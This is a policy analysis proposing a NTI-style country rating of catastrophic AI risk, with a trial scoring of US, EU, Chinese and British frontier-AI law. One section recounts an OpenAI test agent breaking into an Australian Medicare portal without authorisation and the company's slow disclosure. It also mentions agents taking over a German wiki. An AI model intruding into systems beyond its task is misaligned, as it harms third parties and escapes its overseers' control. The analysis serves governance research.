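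The World Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021. Its replacement, *B-READY*, first came out in October 2024. It covered 50 economies, gave no overall ranking, and used company surveys as well as written rules.

Governments that value a ranking have a reason to pressure whoever produces it, and the Bank's shareholders were the governments it was ranking. NTI is less exposed to this pressure because it depends on foundations and private donors. It is most exposed where an answer comes only from a government's word or a researcher's judgement.

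### How to measure the Index's own effect

No published study seems to have separated the effect of the Index from the effects of the summits and the American programmes. Much of the material for such a study already exists in NTI's published scores and answers and in the dated texts of national regulations.

Researchers could start with individual questions. NTI began to ask about cyberattack in 2016, for example, and about suppliers' software in 2026. For each question, they could count the countries without the rule and work out what share of them adopted it each year, before and after NTI started asking. They would then subtract the change over the same years in rules that NTI had asked about all along:

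effect = (new question, after − before) − (old questions, after − before)

Suppose that 4 per cent of the countries without a cyber rule adopted one each year before 2016, and 9 per cent a year afterwards. Over the same period, the adoption rate for rules covered by the older questions rose from 5 to 6 per cent. The estimated effect would be (9 − 4) − (6 − 5), or 4 percentage points a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that pushed governments to improve all their rules at once, such as a summit, but not the effect of a cause specific to cybersecurity, such as news of a large attack. A study would therefore need several new questions on different subjects.

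The recalculated scores would bias this test in NTI's favour. NTI's researchers tended to backdate rules they couldn't date, so the data will miss some adoptions from before the question was added to the Index, and adoption would seem to speed up once the question was added. Researchers doing the study should date the rules from the original texts and leave out those without a date.

The summits offer an easier test. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American organisations, catalogued what governments promised at them. A researcher could count how many of each country's 2010 promises addressed a weakness that the 2012 edition later identified, then do the same for the promises of March 2012, which officials made after seeing their scores. If the Index shaped those promises, the second set should match the weaknesses better. Because the first theft ranking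 covered only 32 countries, only a large difference would be convincing.

NTI could get the best evidence by running an experiment. In 2026, 126 of the 176 countries and areas in the Index had less than a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material and no vulnerable facility. NTI could choose 63 of them at random and give their officials a briefing, with a list of the treaties and circulars they have not yet joined. The other 63 would get the same briefing three years later. If 10 per cent of the second group joined something new during those three years, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent in the first group. It would probably not detect a rise to 15 per cent.

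That experiment would measure the effect of a briefing rather than of the Index itself, which all 126 governments could still read, and it would cover treaties and promises instead of guards. Both limits are acceptable because NTI can choose to give more briefings. The experiment would cost little compared with producing an edition, and it would give NTI evidence of its influence that didn't depend on its own account or a government's.

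## Which countries an AI rating would cover and what it would ask

Nobody seems to have published a rating of countries, or a plan for one, that applies NTI's method to catastrophic AI risk. Several organisations grade companies or countries on AI safety, and a rater can learn from their choices. The country groups and questions proposed below are untested, and no expert panel or government has reviewed them.

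### Ratings that already exist

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, had a panel grade nine developers on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F.

The closest thing to a country ranking is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a team under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It covered 40 countries and put the United States first with 76.0 points, Britain second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. One of its six parts dealt with existential risk. Three-fifths of the score for that part depended on the government's strategy, and the team found no such strategy in any country. The rest came from grades that the Future of Life Institute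 had given in 2024 to six companies, all of them in the United States, Britain or China. If countries with no company to grade, such as Peru, got nothing for this, as seems likely, they scored lower on it than countries whose developers had earned a D. This is the same mistake as scoring Iceland, which has no plutonium, on how well it guards plutonium.

The ranking still attracted attention the same way NTI's did. Economy Middle East reported that Saudi Arabia, which scored 43.9 out of 100, had come first in its region and eleventh in the world.

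Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a Beijing-based organisation published in November. The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries and used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 subjects. This time they did not calculate total scores or rank the countries. They judged that only six countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and only five had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

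Two of their choices improve on NTI's. On questions about practice, they look for a fine, an exercise or an official response, because a rule doesn't prove that anybody applies it. They also require a country to meet named conditions to reach a tier, so several trivial answers can't add up to an important one.

The report is less useful as a guide to catastrophic risk. It groups countries by income, which puts China with Thailand and Mexico. It leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands, without which nobody could make the most advanced chips. None of the 130 questions is about protecting model weights. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, which develop models in China, one of the countries assessed, although they also include researchers from Cambridge and several non-profits.

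### Where to draw the line

An AI rating could have two tables, one for countries that host leading developers and one for countries that don't but have data centres, make chips or have many users. NTI separates its two theft rankings at one kilogram of bomb material, and the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes from year to year. The abilities of the best AI models change much faster, and Lackner and Kara (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that the definition of frontier AI shifts with each new development.

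A rater could use any of these lines:

| Possible line | How to apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Estimate it from the number of chips and the time | Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing |
| Distance behind the best model | Compare results on public tests | A country drops out when it falls behind, though its models are no safer |
| A fixed dangerous ability, such as real help with a biological weapon | Test each model | No agreed test, and some results would have to stay secret |
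| A list of named developers | Ask a panel | Easy to dispute |

Computing is the easiest to observe. Take 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American lawmakers have used. A chip of the kind developers bought in 2023 and 2024 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. With 100,000 chips, the training would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

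A building with that many chips uses well over 100 megawatts and is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues from this visibility that governance can concentrate on five to ten companies. The argument assumes that more computing will keep producing better models. Even if it does, a smaller company can get much of a stronger model's ability for far less by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no computing threshold.

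A fixed dangerous ability would be the closest match to the NTI Index's one-kilogram threshold. Until there is an agreed test for such an ability, a country could enter the first table when a developer there had a model as good as the world's best of a year earlier. It would stay for as long as the developer kept the weights, because an old model is as dangerous as it was when it was new. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, as is the kilogram, which is well below what a bomb needs. Both err towards including too many countries. The rater could also publish the lists that cutoffs of six and eighteen months would give.

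NTI's rule of counting material where it is stored would not work for AI. Cloud companies run copies of the same model in many countries to be near their customers, so counting every copy would put most rich countries in the first table. A better test is whether a developer trains its models in the country or has its head office there, since that government can order the company to stop. Countries that only host running copies would go in the second table, with an extra question on how their data centres protect those copies.

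Here is roughly where countries would fall in late 2026:

| Country or area | Table | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hosts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI |
| China | Hosts | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai |
| Britain | Hosts, probably | Google DeepMind has its head office in London, though its parent is American |
| France | In doubt | Mistral, whose place depends on how far its models are behind the best |
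| Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Others, for now | Train models of their own, probably below the line |
| Netherlands, Taiwan | Others | Make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them |
| Australia, Brazil, India | Others | Many users |

The United Arab Emirates could soon become a host country if OpenAI trains a leading model at the large data centre project it announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

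Three or four countries are too few to rank, because a government could come second by scoring higher than only one or two others. The rater should print the hosts' answers side by side, with scores if necessary, and use ranks only in the longer table.

The countries in that longer table matter more than their nuclear equivalents. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands or Taiwan could therefore slow a careless AI developer abroad, whereas hardly any country without bomb material has similar influence over a poorly secured plutonium store. The rating should have extra questions for them, but not for Brazil, on whether exporters must check who their customers are and whether the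 government can stop a sale.

### Stolen weights

Lackner and Kara describe access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a terrorist group that wants a crude bomb, since enough about the design is already public. Model weights are a similar bottleneck, because training a leading model takes scarce staff and enormous computing power. In both fields it makes sense to guard a few places very well against outsiders and staff. Many of NTI's questions on vetting, working in pairs and cyber defence would need little rewriting for an AI rating.

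Questions about stocktaking would not carry over to an AI rating, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A rater should ask whether developers must record who opens the weights and limit how fast data can leave the servers. At ten megabits a second, sending the same model would take nine days, long enough for somebody to notice.

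Police sometimes recover stolen uranium, but no one can recover stolen model weights, because a thief can quickly make many copies. An AI rating therefore has to count preventing theft much more heavily than responding to it.

Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, have also published model weights that anyone can download, whereas no government makes plutonium freely available. There are good reasons to publish weights, such as letting outsiders study the model, but no regulator can reverse the decision. A question about guarding weights doesn't apply to a published model, so the rater would also need to ask whether developers must test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

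Private companies hold nearly all leading AI models and know much more about them than any ministry does. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, usually know what is at each site, because governments own most of the world's bomb material and license the rest. AI companies under the same federal laws also behave very differently. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66 points and xAI 0.65, on a scale where a C is about 2. National rules can't explain that difference, so readers of a country rating would also need the company grades.

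A host country couldn't get itself removed from an AI rating the way ten countries left NTI's theft ranking, because a government whose only developer deleted its models could not prove that no copies remained. The rating would therefore lose the incentive that removal provides, and a host could improve its rating only by writing and enforcing better rules.

Finally, each new AI model can do things the last one couldn't. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2012, so NTI can wait three years between editions and still ask mostly the same questions. Three years is too long for an AI rating, so an annual edition would be better, with questions that depend on what a model can do instead of naming particular models.

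### Harm that starts at the developer

Sabotage is a weaker parallel, but a sabotaged reactor and a developer's AI models can both harm people far away. AI can cause that harm when a customer misuses a model or when a system acts outside its instructions. In both fields, outsiders depend on precautions at a site they can't inspect.

Sabotage at a nuclear plant requires a saboteur, but an AI agent can break into somebody's computers during an ordinary test, with no attacker involved. Rules that keep intruders out don't help against that, and neither does a design basis threat unless it treats the system itself as a possible threat. A reactor also stays in one place, while a company may run its model for millions of people in a hundred countries, so the danger depends partly on the rules in those countries.

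Neither nuclear security nor AI has an agreed threshold for unacceptable harm. Lackner and Kara note that each state sets its own threshold for "unacceptable radiological consequences", though most choose a level that would hurt people outside the site. An AI rating could also let each country set its own threshold, and ask whether it has defined a serious incident.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. They are right that a rater who treated model weights like plutonium would miss most of what can go wrong with AI, including everything that involves published models. But they are criticizing a system of treaties and inspectors, while a rating borrows only a way of asking questions and can include questions about hospitals or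 banks if those matter more.

### Questions for a country's law

As with NTI's questions, these are about the law, which stands in for practice that outsiders can't see.

| Question | Nuclear counterpart | Text that might serve as a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers protect weights to a set level that rises with the model's abilities? | Stricter measures for more attractive material | RAND's security levels |
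| Must they vet staff with access to the weights, and does the law protect staff who report concerns? | Rules on insiders | None for AI |
| Must they report incidents to a named authority by a deadline, including incidents in tests? | Reporting of theft and accidents | The OECD's reporting framework |
| Must outsiders test the model and its security before release? | Inspections and mock attacks | The EU's code of practice |
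| Can an authority stop a release, or order a company to withdraw a model? | Power to suspend a licence | None |
| Is that authority independent of the companies and of ministries that promote AI? | Independent regulator | The Amended CPPNM |

The biggest gap is the lack of a counterpart to INFCIRC/225. For model weights, the best candidate is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that stops amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states even when theft is a top priority for them.

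RAND's five security levels are defined by the kind of attacker they should stop, while INFCIRC/225 also grades the material being protected. Under the amended treaty, 2 kilograms of fresh plutonium is Category I material and needs the strictest protection. An AI rating would need a similar rule for which abilities require which level, and no international body has set one. The levels also come from one institute in one host country. A rater who scored China against them would soon face the same complaint that Indian researchers made about NTI.

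The network of national AI safety institutes might write a more widely accepted standard than RAND's. By February 2025, nine of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety* had such an institute or something similar. In 2026, NTI began giving countries credit for national centres that support a nuclear regulator, and an AI rating could give credit for safety institutes in the same way. But China did not take part in the network's first meeting, in 2024, so a standard from the network could have the same problem as RAND's.

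An AI rating would have more to draw on for the other subjects. The OECD has published a common list of what an incident report should contain, which the World Internet Conference recommends as a starting point. The conference also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an example of turning vague commitments into checkable requirements. The Amended CPPNM asks states to keep the nuclear authority separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and the same separation would make sense for AI.

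Australia's government has a draft list too. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, it will consider six duties for AI companies:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond when standards change

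Model weights are not mentioned by name, though the first duty could cover them. A rater should give little weight to whether a country requires companies to publish a framework, because a company can meet that duty by writing a document.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Australia's list came out of a case that shows why the reporting question matters. In June 2026 OpenAI was internally testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from papers that a minister released to parliament in November. After the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. It got the server to follow its instructions without a password, read parts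 of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
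| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
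| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

A rater could ask whether a country's law requires AI developers to report incidents to the government by a deadline. For Australia in 2026, the answer is no. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in parliament that reporting incidents was up to them and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (roughly, "Australia tightens oversight of AI in response to an incident linked to OpenAI"). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create a new regulator and make reporting mandatory. If it passes, the answer will change to yes.

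With a limit of 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell Canberra by 15 August, 26 days before it did. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A deadline would take away the choice to wait. The rule would also have to name the office that receives the report, since OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that it is still unclear how long companies will have, but that those reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties.

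But a country could also answer yes because of a law that would not have covered this case. Australian officials rated the impact as low and nobody's personal data leaked, so a duty to report only serious harm would not have applied. A duty limited to products on sale would not have applied either, because the agent was in an internal test. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The question should therefore explicitly cover tests and near misses.

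Australia is not OpenAI's host country either. The rater should also ask whether a host requires its developers to warn foreign governments whose systems they have entered. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent. It obliges a state to tell others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders. Governments adopted it in 1986, months after the Soviet Union was slow to report the Chernobyl disaster.

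Questions about reporting would not have captured the longest delay, the up to 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach, because a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time before it. The company found the breach only by going back over billions of test and training runs. By October, a wider review of its agents was costing more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have become known without OpenAI's email. A separate question could ask whether a country requires developers to keep records of what their agents do in tests and check them within a set time.

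A duty to report also depends on people inside the company speaking up. In another 2026 case, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Whoever is right, the rating should ask about legal protection for staff who report concerns alongside the reporting deadline.

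A rating could also cover the government's own response. The news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office, and a country with a perfect reporting law could be just as slow. Joint exercises might reduce such delays. NTI asks about exercises between site guards and outside forces, and a rater could ask whether the government and the developers practise handling an AI incident together at least once a year.

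Scoring responses directly can reward a country for having had an incident, as this case shows. Under the World Internet Conference's rules, a country can reach the third of the five tiers on incident reporting without any law, provided it has published records of handling an AI incident and has responded officially to one listed in a public database. Australia now has such records, so it could earn that tier because it was hacked and disclosed it. A country that no agent had attacked, or that had not noticed an agent entering its portals, would earn nothing. A rater could print such records beside the score for readers to learn from, without giving points for them.

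## A trial scoring of AI host countries

Australia can make rules for companies that sell to Australians, but the governments where AI developers are based have far more power over them. This section applies eight yes-or-no questions to four of those places: the United States, the European Union, China and Britain. The scores are only illustrative, because no panel has reviewed the answers or weights and no government has checked them. The EU stands in for France because its AI Act applies directly there and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules for the most capable models.

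A place gets a point for a "yes" only if the duty was legally binding and in force on 1 December 2026. The rule must also be about AI, just as NTI credited cyber defence rules only if they named nuclear facilities. American state laws count, at least at first.

### The American rules

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states were still acting without one. The developers are therefore subject to three state laws and one voluntary promise.

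| Rule | Starts | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for staff who report dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audits a year later | Much the same, with reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit |
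| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | A voluntary promise of internal monitoring, outside audits and a board committee |

California's date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and New York's from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template, so a rater can read them together.

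Summaries of these laws contain mistakes, so a rater has to read the statutes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that New York's law requires more than $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost threshold and sets the figure at more than 50 people, as California and Illinois do. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* gives the Illinois threshold for property damage as $1 million, but the bill sets it at $1 billion. None of these mistakes changes an answer below.

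The statutes also let some thefts of model weights go unreported. Under New York's definition, a developer has to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. California uses the same definition, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in a version that predates the governor's signature.

The laws also set no standard for guarding the weights. Developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights and follow what they publish, but each company chooses its own level of protection. The United States therefore scores "no" on protecting weights, though this is a close call.

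### The European Union, China and Britain

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, protect them and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

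The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, but the Commission also funds and promotes European AI, so the EU gets a "no" on independence. A separate, voluntary code of practice adds details the Act leaves out, such as reporting deadlines.

China's main text is its interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company offering a service that could influence public opinion must first have it assessed for security and register its algorithm. Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without being subject to them.

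China's security assessment isn't mainly about catastrophic risk. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with long lists of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. China still earns the point, which depends only on whether an outsider checks the model. Belgium gained points in the nuclear Index through the same weakness, by mentioning security culture in a document.

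The Chinese answers are the least certain of the four. They are based on the 2023 measures and on laws adopted by the end of 2025, and regulators also give companies unpublished instructions. A rater would need a Chinese lawyer to check whether anything issued in 2026 changes the answers.

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government has not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release when their developers agree.

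### Eight questions and their answers

| Question | United States | European Union | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law itself require developers to protect model weights? | No | Yes: AI Act, Article 55 | No | No |
| Does it protect staff who report dangers? | Yes: California | Yes: AI Act, Article 87 | No | No |
| Must developers report serious incidents to an authority? | Yes: California | Yes: AI Act, Article 55 | No | No |
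| Does the law fix the number of days? | Yes: California, 15 days | No | No | No |
| Must they report a break-in by an AI agent that hurt nobody, including in a test? | No | No | No | No |
| Must an outsider check the model or the safety measures? | No | No | Yes: 2023 measures, Article 17 | No |
| Can an authority make a company withdraw a model or suspend a service? | No | Yes: AI Act, Article 93 | Yes: 2023 measures, Article 21 | No |
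| Is the enforcing authority separate from bodies that promote AI? | Yes: California's attorney general | No | No | No |

All four fail the fifth question, which comes from the Medicare case. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian portal in June 2026, but it did not require the company to report this to anyone, because nobody was hurt. The three American laws do cover one kind of incident without injuries. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

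Other answers could go the other way:

- **United States:** a generous rater could give the point for weights.
- **European Union:** "without undue delay" could pass as a deadline.
- **China:** a strict rater could refuse the point for outside checks. A generous one could give two points for rules of 2025 that make companies report serious cyber incidents within hours, although those rules are about networks and not about what an AI model does.
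- **Britain:** a 1998 law protects any worker who reports a danger to health or safety, which covers staff at Google DeepMind without mentioning AI.

If each question is worth one point, the United States and the EU would each score between 50 and 63 out of 100, China between 13 and 50, and Britain between 0 and 13. The United States and the EU are therefore tied within the uncertainty of the scores, and China could be close behind them or well below.

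Yes-or-no answers also don't show how large the penalties are. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could face an EU fine of $600 million. Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Scores under two sets of weights

Each score is the share of available points earned, without NTI's rescaling. Under equal weights, each of the eight questions is worth one point. Under the prevention weights, the questions on protecting model weights, outside checks and withdrawing a model are worth three points each and the rest one, for a total of 14. The prevention weights follow from the argument that stopping a disaster should count for more in an AI rating than hearing of it afterwards.

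The table also shows how changing one rule at a time affects the results. The first figure in each cell uses equal weights and the second uses prevention weights.

| What counts | United States | European Union | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws in force, including state laws | 50 / 29 | 50 / 57 | 25 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| The same, without state laws | 0 / 0 | 50 / 57 | 25 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
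| Laws in force, plus the White House accord | 63 / 50 | 50 / 57 | 25 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Laws in force, plus laws signed but not yet in force | 63 / 50 | 50 / 57 | 25 / 43 | 0 / 0 |

The order in the first row depends on the weights. The United States ties with the EU for first place under equal weights but falls to third, behind China, under prevention weights. California's law mostly helps people find out what went wrong, while the Chinese measures let officials intervene. If the three prevention questions were worth two points instead of three, the United States and China would tie at 36, so a rater could get a preferred result with only a small change to the weights.

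Britain comes last in every row, though it came second in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. It gets no points on the eight questions for its AI Security Institute, which probably knows more about the dangers of leading models than most regulators do. A full rating would need questions about what a government can do as well as what it can demand.

### Whether state laws count

If state laws are not counted, the United States drops from a tie for first place to a tie for last. An American official could call this absurd, because the country's leading developers all do business in California and have to obey its law. NTI doesn't face this problem, since nuclear security is a federal matter in the United States.

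The case against counting state AI laws is that the federal government is trying to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws. None of the federal attempts has been a statute, and a court or Congress could still settle the matter either way.

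Counting state laws also adds work. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, though few deal with frontier models.

Raters could reasonably count a state law if it binds every developer whose presence makes the country a host. California's law passes this test, but a law in a state where only one developer operates would fail. Raters should also publish the score without state laws beside the main score, because the difference shows how much of the country's protection its national government could remove.

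### Whether a promise earns a point

The accord asks companies to use independent external auditors. If the scoring counts it, the United States gets the point for outside checks and ranks first under equal weights. But the accord is nonbinding, and a company that broke its promise would face no penalty.

If the accord counts, other promises should count too. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines and asks for outside evaluation. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five leading American developers, promised to test their models with outsiders and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Of the three Chinese developers named earlier, only Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed, so China gets no credit if a pledge must cover all of a country's leading developers.

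If all three pledges count, the United States and the EU tie at 75 under equal weights, and the EU leads by 86 to 71 under prevention weights. Britain rises from 0 to 25, or to 43 under prevention weights, because Google signed, even though Britain passed no law. Counting company pledges would weaken the rating's main purpose, since a minister could raise the country's score by hosting a summit where companies made promises. NTI caps the points for voluntary commitments, but governments make those commitments, and they at least control the sites or the people who regulate them. An AI rating should list company pledges but give them no points.

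### Whether a signed law counts before it starts

The fourth row has the same scores as the third because the Illinois audit earns the same point as the accord, though the two are very different. An Illinois developer that skips its audit can be taken to court, and the auditor has to describe every material departure from the law. But the audits don't begin until January 2028, and the legislature could change the law before then. New York amended its own law three months after the governor signed it.

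New York's law shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but it adds no points because California had already earned the point for having a deadline. A scale like the one NTI uses for foreign inspections would show this improvement.

Giving credit for a law before it takes effect would help reformers, because the government would be rewarded while voters still remember the law. But it would also reward laws that never take effect. Printing the start date beside a "no" gives readers the same information without that risk.

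A bill should earn no points until it passes, but it is useful to know how much it would change the score. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would require audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. If it passed and the state laws survived, the American score would rise from 50 to 75 under equal weights and from 29 to 71 under prevention weights. The power to suspend internal use would go further than the EU's powers, which cover models on the market.

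The United States can thus rank anywhere from first to last, depending on choices on which reasonable people would disagree. Its rank means very little, and a reader can learn much more from the answers used to calculate it. Whatever the weights, Congress could see from those answers that no federal official can stop a dangerous release.

### How often to publish

NTI published the sixth edition of the Index in July 2023 and the seventh in September 2026, three years and two months later. If an AI rating had come out on 1 December 2026 after the same gap, its previous edition would have dated from early October 2023. Of the ten "yes" answers, only China's two were true then. The other eight, four American and four European, became true during the gap, so for part of that time the published table would have been wrong on a quarter of its 32 answers.

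Yearly editions would have helped only partly. An edition in December 2025 would have included the EU's duties on cybersecurity and reporting. The other six answers changed during 2026, California's in January and the EU's in August, so they would not have appeared until the next edition.

The rater should therefore correct the answers online whenever a law takes effect, and publish scores once a year. January would be a good month to publish, since all three American laws take effect on 1 January. The research would also have to end closer to publication than NTI's does. NTI stopped updating its data for the 2023 edition on 1 April and published on 18 July. With the same delay, a rating published on 1 January 2027 would miss the White House accord.

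The interval matters to governments too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a clause in the FRONTIER Act that would bar new state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel that Keith reported on.

### Who could do it

A rater needs money that doesn't come from the companies or the governments it rates. In AI that is hard to find.

| Possible rater | Who pays | Difficulty |
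|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Private donors, above all Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Campaigns for tighter rules; a co-founder invested in Anthropic |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The Chinese state | China is rated |
| World Internet Conference | A Beijing-based organisation with company members | China is rated, and its developers contribute |
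| OECD or United Nations | Member governments | Several of them are rated |
| NTI, or a new body like it | Foundations and wealthy individuals | American, and many donors own shares in AI companies |

The investor is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Future of Life Institute later gave Anthropic its highest grade. This doesn't prove bias, because an outside panel does the grading, but a company that received an F would bring it up. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the research on AI safety, invested in the same round. Such financial ties will become more common if Anthropic sells shares to the public, which CBS News reports it has registered to do. Any foundation with an ordinary portfolio would then probably own a little of Anthropic, just as most already own some of Google and Meta.

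The version of the Illinois bill quoted above offers a usable standard. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must explain in its report how it handles conflicts of interest. A rater could apply the ban on financial interests to its staff and panel and require donors to disclose their shares. It should apply the same terms to any research company it hires, since such companies often sell their services to governments and large firms.

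A rating from one host country will always look suspect in another, so two small teams, one in Europe and one in Asia, could answer the questions separately and publish every disagreement. This would not persuade everybody, but with eight questions and four places it would take little work. It would also show whether yes-or-no questions produce the same answers from different researchers, as NTI hopes.

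### Whether Washington and Beijing would answer

Neither returned NTI's forms for the 2023 nuclear edition, and they seem no more likely to return forms about AI. The federal government would be in an odd position, because a rater would be asking it to confirm answers about a California law that its own Justice Department has orders to challenge. The rater could send those questions to the state instead. The California Governor's Office (2025) publicized the law when Governor Newsom signed it, so it would probably reply.

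China took part in NTI's checks around 2020, which suggests that its officials don't refuse such requests on principle. They might prefer a rating that their own researchers helped make, and the team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences would be the natural one to ask. The EU and Britain would probably respond, since both publish a great deal about their work on AI.

If a government didn't answer raters' questions, the ratings would suffer less than they do in nuclear security. All ten "yes" answers in the trial come from published texts, so researchers can check them without officials' help and don't need a proxy such as the strength of an army. Raters would need officials mainly for questions about practice, such as whether Chinese regulators ever test if a model will help with weapons.

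Starting in 2028, New York must publish a yearly report on incidents, with companies' names removed, and the Illinois bill requires the same from 2029. These reports would let a rater check whether companies with a duty to report incidents report any in practice.

### Which meetings could use the results

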